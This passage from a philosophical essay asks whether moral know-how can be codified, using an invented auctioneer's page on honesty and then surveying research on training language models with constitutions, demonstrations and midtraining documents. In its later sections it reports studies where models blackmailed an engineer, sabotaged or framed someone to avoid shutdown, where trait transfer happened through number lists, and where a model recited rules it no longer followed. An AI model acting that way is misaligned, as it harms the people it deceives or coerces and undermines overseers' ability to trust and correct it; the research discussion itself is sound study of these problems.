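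McDowell thinks good people have instead a view of how to live, which shapes which facts they see as mattering in a situation. Suppose a woman misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. She cares about her friend and knows he is in trouble, which is enough to explain why she goes. But both would be true even if she went to him against her better judgement. If she goes because of her view of how to live, she sees her friend's trouble, and not the party, as what matters here. McDowell denies that anyone could rank all such concerns in advance. On his view, the most Agnes can write is a set of rough generalisations and some examples followed by "and so on", which will help only readers who have begun to understand.

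### Whether there must be a pattern

Particularists doubt that moral judgement depends on principles, though some allow that moral principles may exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious version of this view, on which a perfect moral judge would need far more than those principles and the ability to apply them.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against bolder versions of the view that moral knowledge can't be fully written down. They begin with the way a verdict changes as we learn more facts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original verdict. Each time, we change our minds because of a fact we can state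 without moral words.

1. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply these words to cases unlike any they have met.
3. They couldn't do this unless wrong acts had something in common that one can describe without moral words.
4. So there is a pattern, and in principle someone could state it.

Some arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose that remarks about auction lots differ in only three ways: whether they are true, whether the buyer asked, and whether the buyer is an expert. There are then 2³, or 8, kinds of remark, and 2⁸, or 256, ways of sorting them into honest and dishonest. Each verdict on a new kind of remark that Lewis learns from Agnes rules out half of the remaining sortings, so eight remain after five verdicts. For any kind he hasn't heard about, four of those eight classify it as honest and four as dishonest. If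 he regards all sortings as equally likely, he has learned nothing about the other three kinds from the five verdicts.

The problem gets much worse with more features. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an essay about learning concepts, calculates that forty yes-or-no features give over a trillion possible examples, and a learner with no preference among the possible concepts would have to see every one. Agnes hasn't seen a trillion remarks, so she must have favoured regular sortings from the beginning, as must everybody who learnt from her.

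This is a strong argument that her verdicts aren't random, but "regular" means regular to someone who learns as she does. Quine (1969) pointed out that learning a word depends on finding the present circumstances similar to past ones. Perhaps deceptive remarks seem alike to people because people have certain interests and worries. A creature that found different things similar might learn from the same examples and treat new cases differently, as Wittgenstein's pupil did. Explaining the pattern to that creature might require describing human beings as well as remarks.

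McDowell had anticipated part of the argument in 1979. He agreed that pupils' ability to judge new cases after a few examples and some talk about them is remarkable, but he thought it would be no less remarkable if they guessed a universal formula from so little. A simpler explanation is that teaching changes which situations strike them as similar. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can accept this, because there may be rules that describe how a child speaks even if she learned to speak grammatically without working out any rules.

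A more serious difficulty is that the best short statements of the pattern tend to use moral words. Colin might write that a remark deceives a buyer if it gives him a false belief about something he is entitled to know. This is useful, but people who disagree about the bungalow will also disagree about what a buyer is entitled to know. Tsu goes further in *Shapelessness and predication*, arguing that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling reason to reject the view that moral concepts are "shapeless", meaning roughly that nothing describable in non-moral words unites the acts they apply to.

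### How long the pattern might be

If Agnes's verdicts follow a pattern, the pattern doesn't have to be short. If the state of her brain settles what she would say about any remark, then a full description of her brain and the laws it follows is a finite text from which someone could in principle calculate all her verdicts. That text would state the pattern, but a human brain has about a hundred trillion connections between its cells. Writing one digit for each, with a million digits to a volume, would take a hundred million volumes.

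A much shorter written account might exist, and nobody has shown that it doesn't. Agnes learnt to judge remarks in a few years, from examples that would fill a few shelves. But those examples were enough because she came to them with a human brain and an ordinary childhood, so their length doesn't show how much a reader without that background would need.

McDowell was therefore too confident when he said that no universal formula could capture a person's outlook, unless he meant a formula that someone could use, in which case he is probably right. Jackson, Pettit and Smith may be right that there is a code in principle, but nobody could learn a code that fills a hundred million volumes.

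A description of Agnes's brain would also reproduce her mistakes, including any long-standing tendency to be a little too suspicious of dealers from the next county. Wilson (2000), in *The Biological Basis and Ideational Superstructure of Morality*, points out that people don't have to accept a theory's next moral judgement just because it has correctly matched many of their past ones. Wilson also doubts that anyone will ever write down morality as precisely as scientists write down physics, because people disagree so deeply about matters like just wars and redistributive taxation. That disagreement is a reason to doubt that there is one set of verdicts to codify. Agnes's and Colin's verdicts could still each form a pattern, but a code for hers wouldn't show that she was right about the bungalow.

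### What rules add to a network

The idea that moral knowledge is in the brain's connections comes from connectionism, the study of thought as the work of networks of simple units. A network receives a case as a list of numbers. Each connection strengthens or weakens the signal passing along it, and the signals combine to produce an answer. When the answer is wrong, training slightly adjusts the connections. After many examples, typical cases of the same sort produce similar patterns of activity, and the network can classify a new case by which typical pattern it comes closest to, without being given a definition.

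In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Paul Churchland thinks that people's moral knowledge works like this and that they can put little or none of it into words. He denies that a list of the rules someone supposedly follows could capture the substance of her moral knowledge. Rules, he says, are useless to someone who can't already recognise the things they mention. For example, a rule against misleading people would be useless to Lewis, because he can't recognise a remark that will mislead them.

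Churchland points out that baboons, wolves and dolphins share, defend one another, compete fairly, cheat and sometimes drive out a member of the group, though they have no language in which to state a rule. He infers that most human social thinking doesn't use rules either, and that people usually turn to rules and arguments when something has gone wrong.

This seems right about much of what Teresa did when she sat with Mr Ellis. It is less persuasive about Agnes, because her honesty is largely about what words, such as "restored" for a chair, lead people to believe, and a wolf can't use words. She also learnt a good deal of that honesty by talking.

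Clark began the exchange in *Word and Action* (2000). He agrees that skills learnt from examples are important, but argues that neither skills nor rules can explain moral thought alone, and that it depends on how the two interact. Churchland illustrates Clark's general view with long addition. Someone who writes down the 6 and carries the 1 is using the paper to do a sum she couldn't do reliably without it, rather than copying out a sum she has already done in her head.

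Moral rules can work in the same way. Agnes has pinned a card above her desk with the question "Would I mind if the buyer knew why I chose these words?" The card doesn't contain her knowledge of furniture or buyers, but when she is tired and wants a sale, it makes her look again at a phrase she would otherwise have let through.

Churchland accepts this picture and says that rules have changed human life more profoundly than Clark claims, by letting people accumulate moral experience over many lifetimes, discuss it together, and punish offences consistently. Clark's reply, *Making Moral Space*, traces their remaining disagreement to the role of moral talk and to what morality and moral progress are. But they seem to agree that a text couldn't replace what is in the network. Clark's view is more useful to Colin, because it suggests that a short text may be worth writing even if it leaves out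 most of what Agnes knows.

### Why a file of weights is not a statement of values

Colin's system is a language model, a network that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Together with the program that runs them, they determine how likely the system is to give each possible answer to any question. In this sense, the file of weights is a complete record of the system's verdicts, although Colin can look up a verdict only by running the program.

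The same file could be said to contain a code, since it is finite and settles cases that nobody has listed. But it consists of numbers to multiply and add, not principles about buyers. No line in it means that deception is wrong, so it gives Colin no claim to agree with or dispute.

The weights also can't serve as a statement of the system's values, because a statement of values has to be something that conduct can fall short of. The same weights produce the system's honesty, its spelling and its mistakes, and they don't separate what it values from the other things it does. If the system tells a buyer that a broken clock works, it violates the statement "This system tells buyers the truth," but its answer doesn't conflict with the weights, which made that answer likely.

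Pavese uses, for another purpose, the example of Miriam, who has been blind since birth, is brilliant with numbers and has never heard of chess. She learns some algebraic rules that are in fact a translation of the rules of chess. When she gains her sight and is shown a chessboard, she finds two ways of matching her rules to the pieces, one of which swaps the king and queen. Pavese says that Miriam understands both sets of rules perfectly but doesn't know how to play chess until she learns which set is right. Similarly, an engineer could know every number in Colin's file without knowing which of them, if any, have to do with misleading people. If he found out and wrote it down, he would have written a new text about the file.

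### What each view implies for an AI

Ryle, Stanley, Williamson and Pavese wrote about what people know. Extending their views to an AI requires an inference they might not accept, and it assumes that an AI can know things.

None of these views rules out writing down a system's moral verdicts. Nor do they settle whether a code could capture those verdicts, because that depends on whether the verdicts form a pattern, not on what kind of thing moral knowledge is. The views differ over whether a system could gain moral knowledge from a text, and whether it would then act on what it had learnt.

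| View of moral knowledge | Can a text be a lesson for an AI? | Will an AI that has learnt it act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intellectualism | Yes, if the AI understands and believes it | Not necessarily |
| Intellectualism with a practical mode of presentation | Not by itself | Not necessarily |
| Pavese's version | Only if the AI can already perform the basic steps | Not necessarily |
| Ability view | Only if reading it gives the AI the ability | Not necessarily |
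| Moral knowledge includes caring | Only if reading it makes the AI care | Yes, unless something outweighs the caring |

Plain intellectualism is the most encouraging view for Colin, since a text can state truths and his system may come to know them. But storing a page isn't the same as knowing what it says. Pavese reports Ellen Fridland's objection that having information can't be enough for know-how, because one must also choose intelligently what to do with it. Intellectualists can reply, as Robert Stalnaker suggests, that knowing something includes being able to use it to guide action. If so, a system that can recite Agnes's page but never uses it doesn't know what the page says.

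Stanley and Williamson proposed in 2016 that skill is a disposition to acquire knowledge. If they are right, Agnes could give the system many truths without giving it her skill at finding new ones. She could add a second page on how to apply the first, but by Ryle's regress argument, the system would also need to know how to apply the second.

If know-how also requires a practical mode of presentation, the system might know everything on the page and still not know how to be honest with buyers. Colin couldn't discover this by asking it questions about honesty, because it could answer them correctly. He would have to watch how it dealt with buyers. If it did badly, he couldn't tell from this view alone what to change.

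On Pavese's account of practical senses, whether a text is enough depends on the reader. "Don't leave the buyer with a false impression" would be enough for a system that can already predict what buyers will infer from a description, but repeating it would be useless to a system that can't. This account is more helpful than the other intellectualist views because Colin could test whether the system can predict what a buyer will think, and then whether it can find a truer phrase. A language model has learnt from a lot of human writing, so it may be able to do both before it sees Agnes's page. But its success would then come more from that training than from the page.

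On the ability view, the system knows how to be honest if it is able to be. A text can describe that ability, and reading the text might produce it, as reading a manual sometimes enables someone to mend a tap. But the swindler was able to be honest too. If the system answered a thousand test questions honestly because Colin had told it to, that would show that it could be honest, but not that it would be when a higher price was at stake.

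The view that moral knowledge includes caring is the only one on which successfully teaching someone moral knowledge also leads them to act on it, at least when nothing outweighs the caring. *Is There Something More Than Knowing-how and Knowing-that?* explains that Confucian philosophers distinguished knowledge of virtue, which inclines people to act, from knowledge that comes from seeing and hearing. On this view, Agnes's page could give Colin's system knowledge from hearing, but the system would know what Agnes knows only if it also came to care about not deceiving buyers.

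It is hard to say what would count as caring in an AI. The system could pass most of the tests Ryle proposed in 1940 for really having a principle. But he also required guilt, and a language model's apology is poor evidence of guilt because the model has learnt from millions of human apologies. Colin might decide he doesn't mind, as long as the system doesn't mislead any buyers. But he would still want to know what it will do when a buyer asks something that neither he nor Agnes ever thought of, and a consistent record of honest answers to familiar questions is only limited evidence about that.

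## Written principles and demonstrations in AI training

Colin has Agnes's page on not deceiving people and a shed full of her old catalogues, which describe thousands of lots honestly without ever mentioning honesty. He could give his system the page or train it on the catalogues. Companies that make language models have the same choice between written principles and demonstrations, and they often use both.

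Colin can use the page in three ways.

1. He can put it in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when he deletes the page.
2. He can use it to grade or revise answers. One copy of the model describes a clock. Another copy reads the description beside Agnes's page and rewrites it, or says which of two descriptions follows the page better. Colin then trains the model on the rewritten or winning descriptions.
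3. He can use it as training text, so that the model learns to predict its words as it learnt to predict the rest of what it has read. One page is too little for this, so developers have a model write thousands of articles, letters and stories about the principles.

Colin can use the catalogues to train the model by imitation. He shows it a buyer's question followed by Agnes's answer, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Or he can show it pairs of answers and mark the one Agnes would have preferred, without saying what the preferred answers have in common. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from preferences like Agnes's.

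Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, used a short list of principles mostly to revise and grade answers. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers, then chose between pairs of answers. The early principles included choosing the response that was least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). In 2024, OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trained models to recall the relevant part of a written policy and reason about it before answering.

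In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a long document, also called a constitution, in which the company tries to explain to its model Claude why it should behave in certain ways. Anthropic accepts clear rules when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Otherwise it prefers "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", though it admits that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate. By good values it means genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it skilfully. Ryle would have recognised both requirements, but he might have questioned how writing a document could meet them.

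OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which includes clauses that constrain what a model may do. OpenAI can test a model by asking questions aimed at a particular clause and checking whether the answers comply. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes such a test. Practical wisdom would be much harder to test this way.

### What the theories would lead one to expect

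If knowing how to be honest is knowing certain truths, a model that has thoroughly learnt Agnes's page should describe auction lots honestly without seeing her catalogues. Ryle would expect the model to resemble his stupid chess player, and would trust the catalogues more, as long as the model wasn't merely drilled on them. Pavese would expect the page to work if the model can already take the steps it mentions. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge includes caring will expect both the page and the catalogues to fail when honesty requires a large sacrifice, unless they make the model care about honesty.

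These aren't strict predictions. If a model learnt the page and then lied, an intellectualist could deny that it knew what the page says. If it told the truth, Ryle could say that it must have had the skill already. But the experiments can still show how much a description affects a model's behaviour without examples, which Colin needs to know whoever is right.

### Whether description alone changes behaviour

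A model may act on something it read in training even when the text is not in its context, which researchers call out-of-context learning. Testing whether a description can have this effect requires a rule the model hasn't met before. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented sea on which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. The clerks follow a charter that never mentions cost. A crew qualifies for a run if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any speciality the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties.

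The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow this charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. The charter documents came to 190 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Both copies then practised on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter. When tested on assignments where the two differed, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues credit Chloe Li and others with first showing this sort of effect, in work on "model spec midtraining".

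Like Wittgenstein's pupil, these models had examples that fitted more than one rule. The documents determined which rule the models followed. The effect is impressive, but the models also trained on the examples, so it doesn't show what a description can do alone.

For a better test, Baines and colleagues used assignments that plainly followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses. The models mastered the other five clauses whether or not they had read about the charter. A model that had read about it followed the two missing clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for one that hadn't. In a smaller model the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. But the documents still contained worked examples of the missing clauses, and when the researchers replaced these with general descriptions, the improvement shrank in both models. In a second experiment, with an invented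 programming language, the more models practised some rules, the less they used the ones they had only read about.

So a description has some effect, but following a rule half the time is too unreliable for most work. Most of these results each come from a single training run, and a different set of documents might have worked better.

Later training can also weaken the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that a model's early tendencies may be hard to overwrite. OpenAI tested that paper's documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy read 340 million tokens of invented articles and stories in which AIs behave well, and another read a matching set in which they behave badly. Both then went through long training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. On multiple-choice questions resembling the stories, the first copy chose better answers than the second. In more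 realistic conversations, the two copies did about equally well on most tests, and neither did worse than a copy that had read no such documents. On tests that gave the models tasks to carry out, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average.

OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made good and bad conduct more noticeable to the model without teaching it which to prefer. The result is weak evidence against a text like Anthropic's, because OpenAI left out the usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and the documents told stories about AIs rather than setting out principles.

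### Examples with and without reasons

The most direct comparison comes from researchers at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put models in fictional scenarios, and some models blackmailed an engineer about his affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials across three scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

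They first trained it on about ten thousand examples in which an AI resists a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples by giving the model that wrote them an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and be open about its doubts, which they removed before training. The AI in the new examples also resisted temptation, but more often discussed why it should. The rate fell to about 3 per cent.

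An intellectualist can cite this result, because the better examples added reasons, and people can state reasons. Ryle could accept it too, since the model saw reasons applied in thousands of cases. The first set of examples seems to have worked more like drill. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the extra instruction probably changed the tone and care of the answers as well as the number of reasons in them.

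In another set of examples, the model advises people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1 per cent, as much as training on about 85 million tokens of resisted temptations. Victor's good advice to his friends does not help his own marriage, but learning to advise others improved this model's own conduct. Advice may carry over to conduct more easily in a language model because it does both by writing text.

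Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, and in others the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but the companies used different documents, models and later training, and nobody has shown which difference mattered. The Anthropic stories describe what their characters think as well as what they do, which may have helped. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know what such stories need to contain.

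Practice can also improve conduct in cases that were not practised. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that reinforcement learning on realistic situations improved a model's conduct in areas outside its training, and that the improvement persisted despite attempts to undo it. Ryle would call that training rather than drill. Whoever sets the rewards still needs a view about what counts as good conduct, so a principle may shape the training even if the model never reads one.

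### Whether a model can say what it has learnt to do

Suppose Colin trains his system only on the catalogues and then asks it how it describes furniture. In January 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models can sometimes answer such questions correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that learnt to make risky choices and, when asked about its attitude to lotteries, described itself as risk-seeking.

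Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated Betley's three experiments while altering very few weights. The models learnt to choose risky gambles, to write insecure computer code, or to steer a person into saying a particular word. Although nobody trained them to describe themselves, they showed awareness of the behaviour in 100 per cent of cases for the gambles, 85 per cent for the code, and 66 and 56 per cent for the two words they tried to elicit.

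These models had learnt by doing and could still describe what they did. But the gambles may have a simpler explanation. Training may have pushed the model towards anything to do with risk, including the word "risk", so that it gives the right answer without introspection. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity. This fits the simpler explanation, although other researchers take a similar finding as evidence of introspection.

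The simpler explanation works less well for an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes. They trained models to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes, much as a buyer might care twice as much about a table's age as its condition. The models could report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same information.

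Models are much worse at describing their own behaviours when those behaviours are more varied. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models habits such as introducing errors only when somebody asks for help with spelling. In one family of models, fewer than 10 per cent of reports were correct, and larger models did no better. The researchers then took many models whose habits they knew and trained a small set of extra weights to make those models describe their habits. With these weights added, the largest model in the family described new habits correctly 77 per cent of the time, so the information was apparently already in the model. Teresa might likewise be able to explain how she knows when to speak to a widower if somebody taught her to describe what she notices.

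Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine existing tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The correlation between the predictions and the behaviour was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means the predictions are no help and 1 means they rank the situations perfectly. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked about capable AI agents in general. The models seem to have had a rough theory of how AIs behave, but no special knowledge of themselves. They also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AIs in general.

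These findings are compatible if models can describe a single strong tendency with an obvious name but can't describe their ordinary conduct. Colin therefore shouldn't rely on asking his system whether it misleads buyers. The failures don't refute intellectualism, since knowing a truth may not require being able to state it.

### Traits that nobody can find in the examples

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described a stranger way to pass on a trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

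1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. They train a student, which is a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" much more often than before.

The lists don't mention cats. If Colin's system had acquired a tendency to exaggerate, it might pass that tendency on to its successor through a column of lot numbers.

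Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers, isn't much like learning a skill, though it may look like learning from a master what no one can put into words. Martin gets better at consoling people by watching Teresa console them, and copying out the ward's telephone numbers wouldn't help him. *Subliminal Learning Is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the effect 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. This suggests that the transfer depends on meaningless peculiarities that the two models share. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments can't show whether the student has come to love cats or is just more likely to mention them. The difference matters if moral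 knowledge includes caring.

The trait can sometimes be put into words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the prompt that would make the teacher's numbers most probable. In 18 of 20 runs they found one that named the right animal, such as a prompt describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Most of the other search methods they tried failed every time. In these cases the researchers had given the teacher its trait through a prompt, so there was a sentence to recover. The search worked less reliably when they produced the trait by altering the teacher's internal activity.

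The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a training method that needs less computing because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, but not when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on irrelevant wording. One student model, trained with a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, chose wolves 98 per cent of the time with that line and 13 per cent without it, compared with 9 per cent before training. The effect is probably not just a quirk of LoRA, since Hu and colleagues produced it by adjusting only the numbers that represent each word in the model, but it is a poor model of moral education.

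### Whether models act as they say one should

A model's moral opinions may have little to do with what it does. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared the values that six models professed with the actions they chose, across cultures and social topics, and found large gaps. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between the values that ten models professed and the values they acted on was 0.3, and it was only slightly higher, at 0.4, for 55 human participants.

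*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the gap between their stated values and their responses remained even when they reasoned explicitly about those values first. Checking and rewriting their final responses helped more than correcting their reasoning. This fits Ryle's argument that acting intelligently does not require thinking about principles first.

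These studies don't show that the models are hypocrites. Most of them count a choice between described options, or a piece of written dialogue, as an action. Somebody who values both honesty and kindness may choose the kind option when the two conflict, and she will then look inconsistent when her choice is compared with her answers to a questionnaire about honesty.

Baines and colleagues have better evidence, because they knew exactly what they had taught. They took the model that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and repeated its training, but in 164 of the 8,192 practice assignments (about 2 per cent) the clerk now ignored the charter and picked the cheapest crew. The new model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about the charter, it still recited the rules and stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before. The model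 made the charter's choice less often when that choice cost more.

By Ryle's tests of 1940, this model knew the charter academically but not operatively. Talking about the charter and assigning crews may be separate habits, so that training can change the second without changing the first. That would explain the model's behavior without assuming that it knew the rules and didn't care, as people say of psychopaths. In a related experiment, a model that reasoned before it answered used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was ignoring some of the rules or had failed to remember them.

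Models that can recite principles sometimes follow them too. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail people less. Perhaps reciting and following go together until later training rewards the model for doing one without the other. Even so, these models gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

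### Getting the principles back out of the examples

Colin could also infer Agnes's principles from her choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a way to do this. A language model reads pairs of answers and people's preferences between them, then proposes principles that would explain those preferences. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. Another model then tries to reproduce the preferences using only the principles, and the researchers keep the principles that work best.

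This tests in practice whether a short code exists. If a dozen sentences reproduced nearly all of Agnes's preferences, McDowell's doubts about codes would look exaggerated, at least for auction catalogues. But the language model reading them already has some idea of what "misleading" means, so its success wouldn't show that anyone could state the pattern without moral words, or that someone without that idea could learn the pattern from the list.

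*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes instructions for repairing a principle that often gives the wrong answer. A model receives cases where the principle fails and cases where it succeeds, and must add conditions or exceptions that correct the failures without losing the successes. McDowell expected Agnes to keep adding exceptions like these to her rule about answering questions on repairs without ever finishing. The method can at least measure how much each new exception improves agreement with the right answers, and Colin might reasonably stop when the improvement is very small.

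### Why good behaviour leaves the question open

Developers usually turn principles into demonstrations before they train anything, which is one reason not to treat these experiments as a contest between knowledge-that, which the principles provide, and knowledge-how, which the demonstrations provide. Kutasov and colleagues made their advice examples by dividing the constitution into sections, having a model invent a dilemma for each, and having it draft and improve the question and the reply. Finally, the model compared the reply with the relevant section and rewrote it. When they left out this last step, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per cent. The constitution clearly mattered a great deal, but the trained model learnt from replies that another model had corrected using the constitution. Similarly, a porter might learn from catalogues that Agnes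 had corrected using her card, without ever seeing the card.

Language models have also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing about lies, promises and excuses. *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts for this reason. If Colin's system obeys the sentence "Don't mislead buyers", the sentence may only have selected which of its existing abilities it uses. A language model is more like a grandmaster whose captain tells her to play for a draw than like Ryle's chess player. The same is true of demonstrations. A model can learn from 164 examples to choose cheap crews partly because it already has the concept of cheapness.

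Finally, more honest descriptions from the system would not settle the dispute, because each side can describe that success in its own terms. When the system writes that a clock's case is old but its movement is new, an intellectualist can say that it knows what the buyer would otherwise have assumed, and Ryle can say that it has learnt to write honest descriptions.

### A cleaner experiment

The charter experiment avoids some of these problems, because no model could have read about the charter before. But applying the charter only requires comparing numbers in a fixed order, which always gives one answer if any crew qualifies. Kindness and honesty don't work that way, so a better experiment would use an unfamiliar rule that takes judgement to apply.

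Suppose the people of an imaginary island think it wrong to "tarn" someone, which means roughly to thank him in a way that makes him feel he must give again. Models have been trained on a lot of text about gratitude, so they would have an advantage over Ryle's chess player, but their training wouldn't have included examples of anyone distinguishing tarning from ordinary thanks. Researchers could train five copies of a model, each on the same amount of text.

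| Copy | What it reads |
|---|---|
| A | What tarning is and why islanders mind it, with no cases |
| B | Thousands of cases in which people avoid tarning, with no explanation |
| C | Cases like B's, each with the reason why the thanks are acceptable |
| D | Cases like B's, each with an equally long remark that gives no reason |
| E | Text about something else |

People should write both the explanation and the cases, so that no model turns one into the other. The researchers should train each copy several times, since a single run may be a fluke. They should then test separately whether each copy can explain what tarning is, can recognise it in new cases, avoids it when nobody has mentioned it, and still avoids it when tarning would bring a larger gift. They should repeat the tests after training the copies on something unrelated, such as mathematics.

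Comparing C with D would show whether the reasons help or whether only the longer examples do. If A recognised and avoided tarning as well as C did, the chess player would be a misleading guide to what models can learn from a description. If A could define tarning but not recognise it, the researchers could give it practice in predicting how remarks make people feel, without mentioning tarning. If it could then recognise tarning from the explanation alone, that would support Pavese's view that a description is enough for someone who can already take the steps. If it still failed until it had seen cases, Ryle's view would be more plausible. If A recognised tarning perfectly but did it whenever it could get a larger gift that way, its problem would be more like Rhona's.

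B's results would be harder to interpret. If B avoided tarning in every new case but couldn't say what tarning was, Ryle would call this know-how without knowledge of the corresponding truths. An intellectualist would answer that B had learnt from the cases what tarning is but couldn't put it into words, and the experiment wouldn't refute this.
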